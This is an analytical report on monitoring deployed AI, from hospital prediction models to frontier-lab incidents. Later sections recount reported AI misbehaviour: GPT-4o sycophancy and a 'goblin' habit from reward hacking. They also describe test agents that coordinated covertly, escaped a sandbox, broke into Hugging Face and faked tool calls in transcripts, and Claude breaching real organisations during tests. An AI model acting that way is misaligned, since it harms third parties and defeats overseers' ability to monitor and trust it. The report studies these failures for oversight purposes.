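Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

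The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a network could do well just by recognising where an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time for both sources.

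This shortcut doesn't help when all the images come from one place. The jointly trained network had an AUROC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at either of the places it had trained on, and the misleading figure was the 0.931. An engineer who pools data from several sites should also score each site separately. (Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% interval for that result runs from 0.745 to 0.885.)

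To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When the rates differed about tenfold, its score rose on the pooled data but not in Indiana. The experiment supports the explanation, but other differences may also have contributed to the original gap. For example, people labelled Indiana's images by hand, while software labelled the others from the radiologists' reports.

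The screening task was simulated, so the study doesn't show what happened to patients. Radiology tools now make up the largest share of healthcare AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), but hospitals have been slow to adopt them and most deployed tools lack robust monitoring.

### Epic's sepsis model

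Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside validations, including a 2021 study by Wong and others, found that the model had poor discrimination and calibration. Across such studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

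The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a second version, released in November 2022, that hospitals train on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

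In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold to give a recall of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
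| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision between 7% and 14% on the same patients. Performance still varied a lot between sites. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases.

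The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis before a usable score was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model could have warned of only about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

The outcome is also partly circular. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. This would favour the new version, since the old one was running silently by then. The researchers think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change and every site had already been using alerts from the old version. They didn't measure whether the new alerts saved lives.

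### What hospitals see when they monitor live models

External validation tests a model over a limited period, but hospitals need to know whether it keeps working. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring in actual operation.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. The study tracked both AUROC and the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, for example, patients given a 90% risk would have the outcome about 82% of the time, and patients given a 10% risk about 18%.

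| Model predicts | Time until outcome is known | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

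For the first two models, the calibration slope fell by 0.13 in the first six months, while the AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that tracked AUROC alone would have noticed the problem late. Clinicians act when the predicted risk passes a threshold, so a calibration error changes how many patients they treat.

Some warning signs could be measured without knowing patient outcomes. The models increasingly ran without some of their inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that hadn't arrived yet. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four models, roughly 3 to 10 times as strongly as changes in patient demographics were. A hospital can easily count missing and late inputs on the day they occur. However, the study can't establish that missing inputs caused the decline, and it doesn't report how many alarms a monitor based on them would have raised or how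 many would have been false.

Monitoring can also detect a real shift in the data that would barely change most patients' scores. In mid-2023, Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, detected a change in the results of a blood test that one of its models used to predict hospital admissions. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), a simulation of the next 18 months found that the change would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%.

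When an outcome takes a long time to observe, a hospital can track an earlier one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival, which would reveal some problems 25 days sooner. This check could miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

#### Deciding what to do about an alarm

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which specify in advance what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what they should do if it changes. The plans cover whether the software is running properly, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. An accurate model that nobody uses would pass the first two checks but fail the third. Such plans take a lot of work, and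 most health systems don't have the staff or money to monitor outcomes comprehensively, according to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement.

The evidence that retraining helps comes from simulations on past records. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the use of a mortality model at seven Toronto hospitals from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining the model when a drift test raised an alarm worked better than leaving it unchanged or retraining on a fixed schedule. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, and training for too long made the model forget earlier patterns. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe because the unchanged model's AUROC could then have been no higher than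 0.56.

None of these studies measured whether retraining or withdrawing a model in live use helped patients.

### How a useful model can appear to lose accuracy

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100. The hospital then starts showing the alerts to clinicians, who treat everyone flagged and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

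| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged, stay well | 80 | 140 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stay well | 820 | 820 |
| Measured recall | 80% | 50% |
| Measured precision | 50% | 12.5% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, and showing them prevents 60 deteriorations. But its measured recall and precision fall sharply, because each prevented deterioration counts as a false alarm. A manager who withdrew the model on this evidence would harm patients. Retraining on the new records could also harm them, since the model would learn that patients like those it flagged have a risk of only 12.5%.

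In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) found the same effect in simulations. Measured accuracy fell further as clinicians acted on more alerts and as treatment became more effective, even though the model's true accuracy did not change.

This may explain some of the decline that Kopanitsa observed. Calibration fell most for the two models that prompted clinicians to act, by listing patients for the ward team or sending alerts. Treating those patients successfully would make their predicted risks look too high. But the share of patients transferred to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so the model's alerts probably didn't prevent a large share of them.

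Acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look accurate. If doctors stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, the patient may die and the prediction will count as correct.

### Measuring accuracy when clinicians act on predictions

**Silent running**, like the shadow deployment described earlier, hides a model's predictions from clinicians so that the hospital can compare those predictions with outcomes the model hasn't affected. Before launch this works well, but it becomes difficult once clinicians rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

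**Withheld alerts** provide the same information after launch. The hospital hides the model's output for a random sample of patients and measures its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult once the alerts are part of standard care. In the example above, measuring recall to within 10 percentage points would require about 61 patients who deteriorate without alerts. To observe that many, the hospital would have to withhold alerts from about 615 patients, and about 37 of those 615 would deteriorate because of it. A smaller sample would harm fewer patients but give a less precise estimate.

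**Causal adjustment** estimates how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. Let e be the resulting fall in the share of all patients who deteriorate. Ansari and colleagues' formulas can be written as

corrected precision = measured precision + e / share of patients flagged

corrected recall = 1 − share of patients who deteriorate unflagged / (share who deteriorate + e)

In the example, e is 60/1,000 = 0.06. Corrected precision is 0.125 + 0.06/0.16 = 50%, and corrected recall is 1 − 0.02/(0.04 + 0.06) = 80%, which are the true values.

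The hospital can't observe e directly, so it has to estimate e from how many more patients receive treatment and how much the treatment helps them. With an estimate of 0.04, it would calculate a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 75%. Estimating the treatment's effect from ordinary records is difficult because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, and the hospital can't prove that it has accounted for every such difference. The method also assumes that the model makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't directly fit Epic's sepsis model, which updates its score every 15 minutes.

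A simpler check is to look only at patients the model didn't flag. If the model affects treatment only through its alerts, these patients have the same outcomes as they would have had without it. In the example, 20 of 840 unflagged patients deteriorate, or 2.4%. If the model's true recall dropped to 60% while it still flagged 160 patients, this rate would double to 4.8%, however well the treatment worked. The hospital would find out that the model was missing more cases, but not how many alerts were unnecessary. An increase could also mean that patients had become sicker in general.

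Ansari and colleagues warn that trying to solve the problem by adding treatment as a model input can make it worse, because the model may learn to associate treatment with high risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a better approach, which is to predict what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. This is best done with data from randomised trials.

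Other methods test whether predictions are changing outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that tries to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that gives a yes-or-no result, and suggests repeating it because the model's influence may change over time.

### Alert fatigue, overrides and over-reliance

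Predictions help patients only if clinicians respond to them sensibly. At the four health systems that tested Epic's new model, between 74% and 87% of flagged visits didn't involve sepsis. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but precision would remain low. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse screen flagged patients or that teams discuss them at meetings.

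The study counted alerts but didn't record how clinicians responded to them. Even if it had, a high override rate alone wouldn't show that staff were careless. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are correct and clinicians override 80. They may have rejected all 80 false alarms, or they may have overridden alerts at random and rejected about 64 false alarms and 16 correct alerts. To tell these cases apart, a hospital needs to know what happened to the patients whose alerts were overridden. In Kopanitsa's data, changes in acknowledgment and override rates had no clear association with calibration, so override rates seem to be a poor substitute for measuring it.

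Clinicians can also trust a model too much, as people did in some of the fact-checking experiments described earlier. This can hide the model's mistakes from a monitor. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report where possible. But the radiologist may have seen the model's output before writing the report. If the model is wrong on 10% of scans and the radiologist accepts half of those errors, the measured error rate will be only 5%. Having a second radiologist read a random sample without seeing the model's output would give a fairer estimate.

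Stanford HAI proposes using several models to estimate how uncertain a radiology model's prediction is, and has applied this to models that detect bleeding in the brain. Clinicians would see the estimate while examining the scan, so they could look more closely at uncertain cases. The estimate, like the model, needs testing in real use, because clinicians may be less likely to check a prediction wrongly marked as certain.

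### Which lessons apply outside hospitals

Any organisation can test a model at a site that supplied no training data, set thresholds locally, and count missing inputs. If one of a lender's branches had far more defaults than the others, the lender's model might make the same mistake as the pneumonia classifier and learn to recognise the branch instead of the risky applicants.

A hospital usually learns what happened to both flagged and unflagged patients during their stay, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The lender therefore can't calculate its model's recall from its own records, even after every loan has ended. To estimate recall, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject. This is the lending equivalent of withholding alerts, and it would mainly cost the lender money.

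Causal adjustment is also likely to be harder outside medicine. Hospitals can often use clinical trials to estimate how well a treatment works, while a company that sends retention offers to customers its model predicts will leave may have no comparable evidence. The company can usually measure the effect directly, however, by withholding the offer from a random group, which doesn't put anyone's health at risk.

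## What incident reports show about monitoring

An incident report reconstructs a single failure after someone has noticed it, whereas the hospital studies measured models over months of ordinary use. The report can show which warning signs staff had, what they did about each one and how long the failure lasted.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

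OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was reward hacking, because the model earned approval by agreeing with people instead of helping them.

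OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A made-up example shows how they could still do harm together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If one new signal gets 15% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher overall, because its weighted lead on the main signal (0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17) is larger than the flattering answer's lead on the new one (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). If both new signals get 15%, the flattering answer scores higher, because its lead grows to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 while the candid answer's shrinks to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

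The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used as a reward signal in training, so it was not a held-out test.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts look more significant in hindsight than they could have at the time. To judge how much weight such doubts deserve, we would need to know how often testers had them about updates that turned out well.

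OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight.

### The goblin feedback loop

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless failure that took much longer to trace. After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few odd metaphors asked the team to check for "goblin" and "gremlin" too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming.

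Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI broke the figures down by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. An average across all traffic would have largely hidden this, because a habit that appears in 10% of Nerdy responses and nowhere else appears in only 0.25% of all responses.

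OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words. This is also reward hacking, since the model had learned an easy way to seem playful.

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became training examples for later fine-tuning, and the examples made the model still more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It didn't report training a model without them, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from reused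 outputs and how much from the original reward changing the model's general style.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, about four months after the first word count, then removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the personality, so OpenAI added a prompt instruction to avoid them. A developer who finds a bad reward therefore also needs to trace where the outputs it favoured have been used.

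### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they all shared a service that supplied software packages. They used it to post messages to each other and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

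About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to reward hacking, because the agents were looking for ways to pass without solving their tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits the earlier experiments in which models cheated on impossible tasks.

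#### The warning signs

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

| Date (2026) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
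| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashed the package service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, then rebuilt the service and fixed the known flaws |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

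OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after staff decided not to stop the June run.

#### How OpenAI discovered the breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data were affected.

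The alert on 19 July came from a different attack, in which agents were trying to gain control of OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI found out nine days after the breach began, and might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked its own systems.

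OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought in many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so a monitor built beforehand might have done worse. It also gives no false-positive rate. And an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

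#### What the outside investigators could not establish

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They conclude that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. It didn't, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out illegitimately.

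The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigators therefore couldn't say whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

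The transcripts were not fully reliable. Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of them, the agent had faked at least one tool call, so the transcript showed a different command from the one it ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones. According to OpenAI's report, none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two reports may describe different logs, but a monitor that relies on an agent's transcript still needs an independent record of what the agent did.

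The AI agents that did most of the analysis for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators saw no sign that the agents lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

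OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its records of cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic had told the models to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test environment, which involved an outside company called Irregular, should have kept the models off the open internet but didn't. The case is less clearly reward hacking than the Hugging Face incident, since breaking into a machine was the assigned task. It is a clearer example of weak oversight, because Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse.

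According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the earliest incidents date from April, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Two of the organisations said they hadn't detected the activity either. The transcripts had contained the evidence, and Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look.

### Pauses and new monitoring rules

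OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees' limited use of the model had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company built new tests from these failures.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

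Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the agents' activity was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the system had rated the alert severe enough.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September 2026. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got around an internet restriction during training on 20 September. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links it to incidents over the summer. The 20 September run may be the one that Pistillo and colleagues describe, which continued for about two and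 a half hours after a monitor flagged it. That was about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allowed, if the rule applied.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Failure class | Missing test or monitor | What exposed the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reward hacking | Test for sycophancy | User feedback | 3 days from the start of release |
| Goblins | Reward hacking | Routine check for verbal habits | Complaints, then word counts by personality | About 4 months from the first count |
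| Hugging Face | Reward hacking and weak oversight | Chain-of-thought monitoring of evaluations | An alert about another attack | 8 days from the breach, nearly 8 weeks from the first sighting |
| Anthropic | Weak oversight | The usual misuse monitoring | A search of old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks from the first breach |

In each case, the company had no test or monitor for the behaviour where it occurred. In July, OpenAI's existing chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the tests in question, so improving their recall wouldn't have helped. An engineer with limited time should therefore first list every place where a model runs, including research models and tests that deliberately switch safeguards off, and check which monitors cover each one.

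Monitoring coverage alone would not have been enough in every case. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, and the company's security tool caught the agents in June. Both times, someone decided that an ambiguous warning didn't justify stopping. Rules written in advance make that decision depend less on who is on call.

OpenAI caught the GPT-4o failure fastest, probably because the change was sudden and users could see it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people saw the new behaviour within hours. Users noticed the goblins too, but that habit grew gradually and seemed harmless. Research agents don't have a large group of users who would notice a problem. Their victims may notice, as Hugging Face did, but two of the three organisations that Claude broke into did not.

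### The limits of incident evidence

Incident reports rarely give a denominator, but Anthropic's is a partial exception. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* counts six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But the six runs came from only three incidents, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rate also depends on how often the test environment was faulty, so it is a poor guide to how Claude behaves elsewhere.

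To judge how much a warning sign meant, we need to know how many similar alerts came to nothing, and that number is missing. If OpenAI's security tool detects harmless network scans every day, the decision of 27 June is easier to defend than if such alerts are rare.

Disclosure is selective too. OpenAI explained the goblins after Wired reported on the instruction to avoid them, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and Anthropic searched its records only after that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Few of these have had a detailed public report.

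Comparing companies by the number of incidents they publish can favour the one with worse monitoring. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and detects 80 of them, while another has 200 and detects 20. If both publish everything they find, the second will seem four times as safe, although it has twice as many incidents.

Finally, the companies involved wrote most of these accounts. They have the best access to the evidence, but also a reason to emphasise safeguards that would have worked. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident only partly solves this problem, because OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies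 from inviting investigators in future.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A complete log would also supply some of the missing denominators if it included alerts that proved harmless.

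## Surveys of practice, expert interviews and legal duties

Most organisations that deploy AI do not publish incident reports or monitoring results, so researchers also ask practitioners what they find difficult. The answers can reveal problems that no benchmark covers, but they are opinions, and several people may be repeating the same opinion.

### How NIST collected and counted comments

Rao and colleagues drew their report on deployed AI, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, from workshops and a literature review. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a larger event for NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250.)

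The review began with papers that NIST specialists recommended. The team followed citations to reach 23 papers, then used searches and suggestions from workshop attendees to reach 87. Staff drafted a set of monitoring categories from the first 23, with some help from three language models, and revised it after hearing from attendees. Two reviewers then assigned each workshop comment to a category, but the report doesn't state how often they agreed. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are not quite verbatim.

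| Category | Question | A difficulty that attendees or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers arrive late or never |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Usage data don't reveal what users intended |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | A model may behave differently when watched |
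| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, but the counts measure how much attention each problem gets, not how common it is. Suppose drift affects 60 of 100 organisations and deceptive models affect two. If attendees make only five comments about drift because it is familiar, but 20 about deception, deception will look four times as important. The organisers also asked specifically about gaps and barriers, so methods that work well were less likely to come up.

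### What practitioners found difficult

Attendees asked how to detect that a model has become stale, what baseline to compare it with and how large a change should trigger action. One also asked how to monitor drift when staff keep intervening in response to the monitor. Hospitals have a similar problem because successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

User feedback is a poor substitute for labels. An attendee expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. If 10% of users are unhappy and half of them respond, while 5% of the others do, more than half of the responses will come from unhappy users. An organisation also may not know who its users are. Attendees pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors, and that employees sometimes use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

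The report mostly records worries about deceptive behaviour. Attendees asked whether a model might try to subvert its monitors, and some of the papers argued that it could. The literature review ended in June 2025, before much of the evidence described earlier on evaluation awareness and on agents evading checks, so it is a limited guide to how models behave now.

Information sharing is difficult because no organisation sees the whole system. A developer knows how it trained the model but may not know how customers use it, and a company that builds a product on the model has the opposite problem. Incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets, legal exposure and privacy promises to customers.

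Monitoring also costs money that customers may not want to spend. Attendees mentioned computing costs, especially for long agent tasks, and a shortage of qualified staff. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from full human-subjects review. These comments don't show how much organisations typically spend on monitoring or what share do none.

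### The UK institute's interviews

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, assessed whether overseeing AI will become harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on a literature review, their own analysis and 25 interviews with people from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things overseers can observe: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions, and its communication with other AI systems. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. For example, models might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions, so that the model in use is no longer the one testers examined.

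The researchers rated how likely each problem was and how badly it would damage oversight. "Likely" meant a 55–75% chance that the problem would reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. These percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies. The study concludes that current oversight will probably erode unless developers act, although each problem is uncertain. That argument is weaker the more the problems share causes. With 20 independent problems, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88%. If all 20 had the same cause, it could be as low as 10%.

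Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks present oversight is fairly good and that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. He makes exceptions for careless work and for hidden behaviours that the model itself is unaware of. Real use can't fully test this opinion, because nobody can count the misbehaviour that went unnoticed.

Some measurements now support the forecast. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties monitoring relies on have weakened in UK AISI's tests of new models, some faster than they expected. This is stronger evidence than the interviews, though UK AISI is checking its own forecast.

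### Disagreements among experts

#### Hidden reasoning

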